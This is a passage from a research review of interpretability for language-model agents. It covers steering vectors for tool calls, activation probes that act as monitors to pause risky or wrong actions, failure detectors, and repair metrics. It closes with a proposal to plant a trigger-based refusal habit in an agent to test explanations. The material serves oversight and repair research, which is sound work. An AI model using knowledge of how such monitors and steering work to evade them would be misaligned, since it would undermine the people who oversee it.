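2. A group of weights extends each mark by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights pass these back along the path, which erases a route that leads nowhere.
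4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

In the 2024 study, researchers concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing plans, partly because a probe for the value of each plan had failed. The later study changes that conclusion because it found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. The failed probe was therefore poor evidence that no such mechanism existed.

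The explanation also suggested a repair. The network had trained on 10×10 boards and failed on zigzag levels of 16×16 or larger, however long it waited. If it builds plans by extending them square by square, stronger extension weights should sustain longer plans. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, and a factor of 1.4 solved a 40×40 level. A benchmark would also need the break rate, here the share of ordinary levels that the altered network no longer solves.

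Taufeeque and colleagues describe their explanation as partial. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the 37 non-path channels still impaired the network somewhat. When they predicted each channel's activity from the board and the later moves, the correlation was 66 per cent for channels that track boxes and 48 per cent for those that combine several directions. They consider these figures lower bounds because their simple prediction leaves out plans that the network computed and then discarded. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately. However, they did not search for combinations of channels whose removal would expose a missing part of the explanation, although Wang and colleagues had done a similar search in GPT-2.

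### A direction for calling a tool

Language-model agents have no board to compare with, but researchers can change one word of a request and see whether the decision changes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, the study in which patching one layer restored the decision to call a tool, changes the verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept 500 pairs of prompts in which the verb made this difference, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

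They averaged the difference between the two prompts' activations at layer 24, at the last position of the prompt:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\big[h(x_i^{\text{write}}) - h(x_i^{\text{discuss}})\big]$$

Here "write" and "discuss" each stand for a group of five similar verbs. Adding this vector made the model call a tool on every "discuss" test prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" test prompts. The average logit for a tool call was 25.11 on "discuss" prompts and 32.28 on "write" prompts. Adding the vector raised the "discuss" average to 32.50, so it recovered (32.50 − 25.11)/(32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03 of the gap. This ratio has the same form as MIB's faithfulness score, but it is computed for a single direction rather than a circuit.

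The evidence suggests that "discuss" suppresses tool use, not that "write" triggers it. The model called a tool with a probability of 0.85 after a neutral request, compared with 0.004 after "discuss". The tendency to call tools comes from the scaffold. When the researchers removed the template that shows how to format a tool call, the probability fell almost to zero. With only the template, it was above 0.99 for both kinds of request. The descriptions of the available tools made the model more sensitive to the wording.

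The difference between the two kinds of prompt develops mostly in layers 20 to 23, and feed-forward blocks contribute 77.7 per cent of it. The researchers split these blocks' output into features and found that verbs like "discuss" activate features whose output opposes the tool-call direction. Switching off the five strongest of these features, out of 655,360, raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" prompts from zero to 25.5 per cent. The five features therefore cause part of the suppression, but most of it remained when they were off.

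The researchers then tested the vector outside coding tasks.

| Setting | Calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Calls caused by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email, with the vector rescaled | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with no action verb | 93.1% | – |
| Telephone-support conversations from τ²-bench | 36.7% | 70.0% |

The conversations in the last row are closest to an agent's normal work, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and at least 16 tools. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent of the decisions, so the effect of the original vector does transfer to these conversations. But the model still made nearly two thirds of the calls after the subtraction. Either it has other routes to a tool call in long conversations, or the vector was too weak there. The method also worked on six other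 models, though much less well on Granite-3.3-8B, where subtraction stopped only 35.5 per cent of calls on requests without an action verb.

The study doesn't evaluate whether a call was appropriate. If a request needs a tool and subtracting the vector prevents the call, this counts as a success in the experiment, although it would be a new failure for a user. The vector also doesn't fully explain the decision, because the researchers report needing many distributed components to reproduce it closely.

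### Probes for needed and risky calls

To detect mistakes, a monitor needs a label for what the agent should have done. Tatsat and Shater take this label from a function-calling dataset published by NVIDIA, which records the correct next action at each step of many runs. One probe predicts whether that action is a tool call, and a second predicts the call's risk. Lookups are low risk, creating or changing a record is usually medium risk, and logging in or sending a message to someone outside is high risk.

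Both probes read sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-OSS 20B or Gemma 3 27B just before the agent acts. If the first probe indicates that a tool is needed but the agent is about to answer without one, the monitor can pause the run. SILENT-Bench's detector, by contrast, warns that something is unusual but does not identify what it is.

On held-out steps from the same dataset, the probe for tool need was stronger and more stable than the probe for risk, which depended more on the data and on how the risk classes were defined. A probe on the raw activations predicted better than one on the features, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because a person can see which ones triggered a warning. The risk labels come from groups of keywords, so the risk probe may partly detect the vocabulary of a request rather than how dangerous the action is.

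Tatsat and Shater also set the most important features to zero and ran the probe again. They caution that this shows only what the monitor relies on. The model did not choose its action again, so the test can't show whether the features cause a tool call. Testing that would require changing the features while the model generates its reply, which they leave to future work.

### Corrections as ground truth

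A supervisor's correction marks a moment when an agent made a wrong decision. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) proposes using these moments to find the computation responsible. In the paper's experiments, a fixed rule issued the corrections, and people then checked the rule.

The researchers first planned to study agents that repeat a question after the user has answered it. Three models did this in 45 to 67 per cent of episodes. The researchers then found that the scaffold didn't show the agent its own earlier question. Once it did, the repetition disappeared in both models they retested. A search for the responsible attention heads would have been misdirected, because the fault was in the scaffold.

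They studied unnecessary questions instead. The agent sees a short request, such as "send the draft addressed to Sam", and a workspace with three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once where only one item fits and once where the request is ambiguous, so a program can determine whether a question was necessary. An independent annotator judged 60 episodes without seeing the correct answers and agreed closely with the program's labels (kappa = 0.90). Corrections from real workplaces would probably be less consistent, because supervisors miss errors and correct matters of taste.

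The method requires models that ask unnecessary questions on some clear requests and act on others, and only five of 13 model families did both. Four of the five asked on 84 to 90 per cent of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked on 36 per cent.

Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe to predict, at the end of the prompt, whether the agent would ask. They then changed the activation only along the probe's direction $d$, a vector of length 1:

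$$h' = h + (s - d \cdot h)\,d$$

In the mild version, $s$ is the average value in episodes where the agent acted. In the strong version, $s$ goes beyond that average by the full difference between the averages for acting and asking. The table shows how many unnecessary questions turned into actions.

| Model | Layer | Strong change | Mild change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 97% | 20% |
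| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 | 100% | 75% |

Random directions had no effect at these layers, but the researchers tested them only with the mild recipe. The fair comparison is therefore between the last column and zero, which is less impressive than the headline figures. The strong change can't simply have disrupted the model, because 95 per cent of the altered replies on Qwen acted on the right item.

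An agent might ask an unnecessary question because it has misread a clear request as ambiguous. To check, the researchers trained a second probe to detect ambiguity. In four of the models, its scores indicated a clear request whether or not the agent asked. On Qwen, the average scores were −2.22 when it asked and −2.65 when it acted, where negative means clear. The researchers also edited the activations in Qwen and Gemma along this probe's direction. Making a request look even clearer removed at most one of 74 questions, and making it look ambiguous caused at most one in 12. Better ambiguity detection would therefore probably not help these models. But Phi-4 scored −12 when it asked and −41 when it acted, so its unnecessary questions may come from real uncertainty.

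The negative result is limited because the researchers edited only the last position of the prompt, and the model may get the same information from the list of items.

### Steering worked better than editing the weights

Zavattari and colleagues used both probes to steer Qwen. They changed the activation only if one probe rated the request as clear and the other predicted a question. In three tests of 200 new episodes each, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. They also simulated a supervisor who watches only some of the episodes, and defined the supervisor's burden as

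$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}$$

where $W$ is the number of episodes watched, $I$ the number of corrections and $N$ the number of episodes. Steering reduced this burden by 73, 91 and 87 per cent. An instruction in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased it in all three tests.

With steering, the agent also acted without asking slightly more often when requests were ambiguous. The counts rose from 8, 6 and 5 to 11, 8 and 9 out of about 100. The formula gives this mistake the same weight as an unnecessary question. For the refund agent, an unnecessary question would waste a minute of the customer's time, while acting without asking could mean refunding the wrong order.

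On Gemma, a direction obtained by telling the model always to ask or never to ask reduced the burden by 89 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the direction learned from corrections. The researchers conclude that the precision comes from the rule about when to steer, and that the best direction varies by model. This weakens the claim that the corrections point to one specific computation. The two directions overlap substantially on Gemma, so the one learned from corrections may partly represent a general style of reply.

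The researchers then tried to build the repair into the models by training small additional weight matrices on the corrections, either only in the layers around the one they had located or in all layers. An edit passed if it halved the corrections and the burden, eliminated at most 10 of about 100 necessary questions, and lowered general ability by at most 5 points.

| Model | Edit near the located layer | Edit in all layers |
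|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3; too few necessary questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | Failed its only run; never asked | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3; too few necessary questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3; lost most necessary questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3; reduced the burden too little in the other two | Passed 3 of 3 |

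Across the models, the targeted edit passed in 4 of 13 runs and the untargeted edit in 9 of 13. Knowing where the decision can be changed was therefore a poor guide to where to edit the weights. In the failures on Gemma and Nemo, the edit removed nearly all questions, including the unnecessary ones. A score based only on the original failure, asking unnecessary questions, would have rated the edit a success.

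Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which edit would work. They wrote down a rule based on how much the two steering directions overlap, and it failed on the next model. A revised rule based on the depth of the located layer also failed later. They then stopped, because with only five models they could always have found a third rule that fitted.

### The six studies compared

In the table, "partly" under faithfulness means that the researchers changed the behaviour by changing the named state, but did not check whether the named parts could produce the behaviour without the rest of the network.

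| Study | Environment | Source of truth | Intervention | Faithfulness | Completeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban, mostly specially built levels | Board and later moves | Add probe vectors to the plan | Partly | No | Partly: steering, including on levels the agent normally fails |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Sokoban, difficult standard levels | Board and later moves | Set the probe's reading | Partly | No | Partly: waiting time prevents some failures |
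| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Sokoban, standard and enlarged levels | Board, later moves and weights | Erase or edit channels, scale weights | Partly | Partly: 21 of 96 channels unexplained | Yes, on selected large levels |
| *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* | Coding requests and support conversations | The changed verb and the model's decision | Add or subtract one vector | Partly | No | Control only, not repair |
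| Tatsat and Shater | Recorded function-calling runs | Correct next action in the dataset | Remove features from the monitor | No | No | Warnings only |
| Zavattari and colleagues | Workspace with three items | Rule checked by people | Steer activations, edit weights | Partly | No | Yes, including side effects |

The table shows that researchers tested control much more thoroughly than completeness. This is probably because an environment with a known correct action makes it easy to count repaired failures but doesn't show which components an explanation should include. Only the 2025 Sokoban study tried to account for every channel, and its network was more than a thousand times smaller than any of the language models.

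The studies also differ in how much of a run they explain. Bush and colleagues followed the effect of a changed plan to the end of a level, while the interventions on language models concerned a single choice, to call a tool or to ask a question. None of the six studies tests an explanation of a mistake that develops over several steps in a language-model agent.

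## Whether an explanation helps to repair or prevent failures

Researchers can often change an agent's decision without being able to explain it, and the new decision may be no better than the old one. A test of actionability must therefore measure whether the agent improves and whether the explanation contributed to the improvement.

### The case for actionability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability research lacks evaluation criteria more than methods. They call a study actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. Only decisions that people would not otherwise have made count as actions. Suppose an account of the refund agent's attention heads leads a developer to delete the old memo with the 14-day limit. If reading the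 prompt would have led the developer to the same decision, the account was not actionable.

Orgad and colleagues rate actionability on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely a study specifies the action, and *validation* is how well it has tested the result. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. They also rate early circuit research low on both, but consider such exploratory work necessary.

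For actions that change a model's output, they propose four criteria:

- The action should work better than prompting or fine-tuning.
- Intervening on the named components should have the predicted effect.
- The finding should hold for other inputs, training seeds and models.
- Unrelated behaviour should stay the same.

Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, and the first criterion is meant to correct this. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

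They also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding is not an artefact of the analysis. This argument is only partly convincing, because a repair can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong.

### Four scores and a base rate

For an agent, these criteria give four scores. The first two are the fix rate $\phi$ and the break rate $\beta$. The third is transfer, measured by taking both rates again in a new tool format or on new tasks without adjusting the repair. The fourth is the gain over the best repair possible without the explanation.

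If a share $p$ of actions fails without the intervention, the share that fails with it is

$$p' = p(1-\phi) + (1-p)\beta$$

The table applies this formula to the web-agent case study, where steering fixed 85 per cent of invented actions and broke 7 per cent of valid ones.

| Errors per 1,000 actions before | Errors that remain | New errors | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 326 (the web agent's own rate) | 48.9 | 47.2 | 96.1 |
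| 100 | 15 | 63 | 78 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 66.5 | 74 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 69.3 | 70.8 |

At a failure rate of 10 per cent, steering turns 100 errors into 15 + 63 = 78. That is a reduction of 22 per cent, although the fix rate is 85 per cent. Steering reduces errors only if

$$p > \frac{\beta}{\phi+\beta} = \frac{0.07}{0.92} \approx 7.6\%$$

Below that rate it does more harm than good, unless the original errors are much more costly than the new ones.

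Steering that reduces errors in one setting can increase them in another. It lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues changed the format of the action list. For example, an agent might make 100 errors per 1,000 actions without steering. If a new format lowers the fix rate to 60 per cent and leaves the break rate at 7 per cent, steering leaves 40 of those errors and breaks 63 of the 900 correct actions, for a total of 103 errors.

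The damage also accumulates over a run. If steering breaks each valid action with probability 0.07, independently of the others, it leaves all ten valid actions in a run intact only 48 per cent of the time ($0.93^{10}$). Some agents will recover from a broken action, so a benchmark should also count completed tasks.

The fourth score needs a fair baseline. For invented page elements, the baseline could be a program that checks each action against the list and makes the agent choose again if the action is missing. This would leave every valid action alone, so steering would be compared with a break rate of zero. For errors that no program can recognise, the baseline could be an instruction in the prompt or a developer who has only the transcript. A third group could receive a sham explanation that names random attention heads, to test whether the content of the real one matters. All groups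 need the same number of attempts, as *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends for comparing responses to a failure alarm. Otherwise an agent may succeed only because it got a second try.

### A changed decision and a repaired one

A fix rate also depends on what counts as fixed. The web-agent study accepted any action on the list, even if it didn't help with the task. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) applies a stricter test to models that must choose whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for information or decline. When a model wrongly calls a tool, only one of the other three options is right.

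Li and Li train a classifier on a model's activations to recognise a particular error, such as calling a tool when the model should decline. When the classifier detects that error, a program runs the prompt again and adds a matching vector to the activations. Let $A$ be the number of errors that become the right decision, $O$ the number that become a different error, and $B$ the number of correct decisions that the vector spoils. Then

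$$\text{net gain} = A - B \qquad\qquad \text{target-hit rate} = \frac{A}{A+O}$$

On Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier flagged 200 errors. The vector changed 107 of them to the right decision and 46 to a different error, and left 47 unchanged. The classifier also flagged 93 correct decisions, and the vector made 52 of them wrong. The net gain was 55 correct decisions (107 − 52), but the target-hit rate was 70 per cent (107 of the 153 errors that changed), and more than half of the flagged correct decisions became errors.

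Steering broke 56 per cent of the correct decisions that the classifier flagged, or 20 per cent of all 264 correct decisions. The first figure measures how often the vector does harm when it is applied, and the second how often it does harm overall. Steering only when the classifier was very confident did not help much. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.9, the vector broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

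The same change in a model's behavior can repair an error, replace it with another or do damage. In an example from the paper, the model switches from searching for flights to asking the user for information. This is a repair if the user left out the departure city. If the user wanted something the tools can't provide, the model should have declined, so asking is a new error. If the request was complete, the search was correct and the switch does damage.

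On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared steering with a correction that shifts the output scores of the possible decisions without using the model's internals. The net gain was +38 for steering and +35 for the output correction. Steering changed 52 decisions, 14 of them to another error, while the output correction changed 58, 21 of them to another error, but this difference was not statistically significant. Access to the activations therefore produced little measurable benefit over a simpler repair.

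Random vectors of the same strength serve as a control for whether the real vector's direction matters. On Qwen3-8B, the best of 59 random vectors produced 8 right decisions, compared with 38 for the real vector, so the direction clearly mattered. On Mistral-7B, the real vector had a net gain of +12, while random vectors averaged +29. Without the control, the gain on Mistral would have looked like a targeted repair rather than the effect of a general disturbance.

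Li and Li accept a repair only if its confidence intervals meet thresholds set in advance. Of the three models they tested this way, only Qwen3-8B passed, with a target-hit rate of 73 per cent (interval 60 to 85). Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B reached 58 and 63 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, the repair broke none of the six correct decisions that the classifier flagged, but with so few cases, the true break rate among such decisions could be as high as 39 per cent. The test also ends when the agent chooses an action, so it doesn't show whether the agent completes its task.

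### Repairs that suit one agent

A repair can also help one agent but not another. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, collected failed runs, proposed single-step repairs for each, and had several agents continue from the repaired step. A repair's net gain for an agent is how much it raises that agent's chance of success compared with keeping the original action. ReplayRCA's causal repair score measures the same difference, but Liao and Liang also vary the agent that continues after the repair.

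One study measured how much an agent loses when another agent's runs determine which repair it gets. The main agent was Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Selecting repairs using five runs per candidate by the larger Qwen2.5-14B, instead of five by the 7B agent, lowered the average gain in success probability by 0.25. Selecting repairs at random lowered it by 0.71. In WebShop, a simulated store, using the larger model's runs lowered the reward by 0.07, while random selection lowered it by 0.16.

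One reason is that the larger model may already succeed at the point where the smaller one needs help, so the repair doesn't help it. In one run, the 7B agent's best repair was going to the fridge at step 0, but the 14B model's best repair was at step 20. This can't be the whole explanation, because in 41 of the 60 runs the 14B model succeeded less than half the time without help at the point of the 7B agent's best repair. In those runs, the 7B agent still did 0.17 worse with the 14B model's choices of repair.

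Liao and Liang also reran 37 cases in which the two models had favoured different repairs. On average, each model still did better with the repair it had favoured, by 0.33 for the 7B model and 0.18 for the 14B model. The opposite preferences were statistically significant in only 8 of the 37 cases, so the study shows that true reversals exist but not how common they are.

The 7B agent's successor, produced by one round of fine-tuning on repairs, was an even worse evaluator than the 14B model. Its choices led to a loss of 0.55 to 0.60 for the original agent. The successor no longer needed help at many of the same points, so it could hardly distinguish between repairs that made a large difference to the original agent.

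Some of this knowledge does transfer. In ALFWorld, when the step was fixed and only the best action there had to be chosen, the other models' choices helped the 7B agent about as much as its own (0.68 and 0.73, against 0.72). The same action was usually best for all the models. The choice of where to intervene did not transfer, and an explanation of a trajectory-level failure should supply that choice.

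A benchmark should therefore state which agent and version carries out each repair, and test repairs with that agent. This need not take many runs, since three per candidate by the 7B agent did almost as well as five. The study covers only small open models and repairs to single actions. Repairs to a model's internals probably transfer even less well between models, because a steering vector can't simply be added to a model whose activations have a different number of dimensions.

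### Accurate warnings that make agents worse

Preventing a failure requires predicting it before it happens, but Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that a better failure detector doesn't necessarily prevent more failures. They trained a small language model to predict failure during a run, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted a failure, a program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the prompt.

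On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0 to 38.5 per cent with the least harmful version. Qwen-3-8B's fell from 57.0 to 54.7 per cent, and GLM-4.7's stayed at 70.3 per cent. Much of the harm came from interrupting agents in their first two steps, when they were already on the right track.

Vasudev and colleagues apply the break-even formula to whole runs. If an intervention rescues a share $r$ of failing runs and disrupts a share $d$ of successful ones, it helps only when the failure rate exceeds $d/(r+d)$. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, $r$ was about 12 per cent and $d$ about 56 per cent, which gives a threshold of 82 per cent. The agent failed about 89 per cent of the time, so the formula predicted a small benefit. On all 202 tasks, the warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

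Even if predictions had been accurate enough for the program to intervene only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by just 4 to 8 points. More informative warnings had mixed effects. When the agent's own model explained what seemed wrong, Qwen's success rose from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent, still below the rate without any intervention, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 per cent. Those explanations may have been wrong, so the experiment doesn't rule out that correct ones would help.

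A detector can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks instead of runs that are going wrong. Suppose an agent fails 10 per cent of its runs on an easy task and 90 per cent on a hard one, with the same number of runs on each. A detector that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish a good run from a bad one on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* therefore recommends reporting AUROC within each task as well as overall. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) similarly compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

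Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, compared how well 14 measures of an agent's uncertainty detect failing runs and find the step where correction helps. They corrected 1,864 runs at every step except the last, using four kinds of message, and let each of about 82,000 continuations finish. The measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding the step to correct. On Qwen3.6-35B, measures that ranked higher at one task tended to rank lower at the other (correlation −0.41). Correcting successful runs at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.32.

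Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured effect of each correction and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. The monitor raised scores in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. A monitor can therefore prevent failures when it learns where intervention helps, not just where failure is likely. This one uses no mechanistic explanation, so it is a strong baseline for any method that does.

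Explaining and preventing failures therefore need separate scores, as the results of ReplayRCA also suggested.

### When repair and explanation come apart

Researchers could use steering vectors to control whether a model refuses a request before they could explain how the vectors worked. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used activation patching to show that the vectors act mainly through what attention heads write, not where the heads attend. Freezing the attention pattern reduced the steering effect by only 8.83 per cent. Because the repair preceded this explanation, its success could not have been evidence for the explanation.

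The explanation led to a further improvement by letting Cheng and colleagues remove 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's dimensions while keeping most of its effect. This would count as an actionable insight if the smaller vector is useful in practice, for example because it causes fewer side effects. A benchmark could measure those side effects through the break rate.

A true explanation can also have little practical use. In the web-agent study, the action list influenced the agent's choice, but Aghzal and colleagues concede that knowing this leaves "no clear handle for intervention". A developer can't delete the list, because the agent needs it to act.

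Activations can carry information about an error without providing a way to correct it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that steering along directions associated with correct reasoning in arithmetic problems improved some answers and worsened others, with no consistent gain. More frequent steering changed more answers but did not reliably improve them.

The work on enlarged Sokoban boards is a better example of an explanation that led to a repair, because the researchers used the account of how the network builds plans to choose which weights to strengthen. A benchmark could require researchers to submit their explanation, the proposed repair and its expected side effects before they see the test failures. An accurate prediction would support the explanation more strongly than a repair whose steering strength was chosen by trial and error.

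### Transcript analysis as an alternative

Developers may not need mechanistic explanations if transcripts and behavioural tests already show how to fix an agent. There is good evidence for this. In ReplayRCA, language models given only transcripts proposed repairs that raised success by up to 51 points over the placebo. Zavattari and colleagues stopped their agents from repeating questions by correcting the scaffold, which required no knowledge of the model's internals.

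*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of explaining agent failures. The first, attribution, assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for a prediction. The second applies six checks to the transcript, such as whether the agent chose suitable tools and kept track of the situation. GPT-5 applied the checks to 50 runs on airline tasks and 33 runs on web tasks.

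On the airline tasks, agents tracked the situation poorly in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. They succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with this problem and 73.5 per cent of runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that transcript checks locate failures in individual runs, whereas attribution only ranks what matters in general.

This comparison doesn't show that mechanistic methods are unnecessary. Chaduvula and colleagues applied attribution to a simple statistical model that predicted success from the six checks, not to the agent's model, so the attribution could hardly have revealed more than the checks contained. They also did not test whether fixing the problems would have made the runs succeed. The sample is small, and the paper's percentages for the airline tasks imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while its counts are 28 and 22.

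In reply, Aghzal and colleagues point to rare failures, which behavioural tests can miss and an internal monitor might catch. This is the most important potential advantage of mechanistic explanations, but intervening is also most likely to do harm when failures are rare. If one action in 1,000 fails and a repair fixes 85 per cent of failures, it must break fewer than 9 in 10,000 valid actions to reduce errors. A monitor could instead alert a person, which would not directly break valid actions, but the person would have to spend time on each false alarm. To support the reply, researchers would have to show that an internal monitor catches rare failures that a transcript monitor misses at the same false-alarm rate.

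### Training as an alternative

Another objection is that developers can train failures away. Liao and Liang provide some evidence for this, although they were studying a different question. Their method, training an agent on repairs, required no knowledge of the mechanism behind its failures. Before training, the 7B agent succeeded in 12 per cent of continuations from selected points in its failed ALFWorld runs. After one round, two versions succeeded in 46 and 36 per cent. Two others, whose training left out the repairs proposed by a planning program that could see the whole environment, reached 31 and 21 per cent.

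Using a mechanistic finding to choose which layers to train doesn't always help. In Zavattari and colleagues' study of unnecessary questions, training all layers passed the researchers' tests more often than training only the layers near where they had located the decision. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that many lines of interpretability research still lack decisive evidence of an advantage over the alternatives.

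Aghzal and colleagues accept that better training will reduce failures, but they worry about the hidden damage it can do and suggest that knowing the mechanism could make training more precise. Their worry is plausible, since some of Zavattari and colleagues' edits made models stop asking even necessary questions. However, a behavioural test revealed that damage, so finding it did not require mechanistic analysis.

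Researchers could test directly whether an explanation helps with repair by planting a failure. For example, they could plant a habit of refusing refunds in an agent, with several triggers, then train it away using only some of them and check whether a mechanistic explanation predicts which of the remaining triggers still cause refusals. If it predicted this better than a person using the same number of behavioural tests, it would have shown an advantage over behavioural testing.
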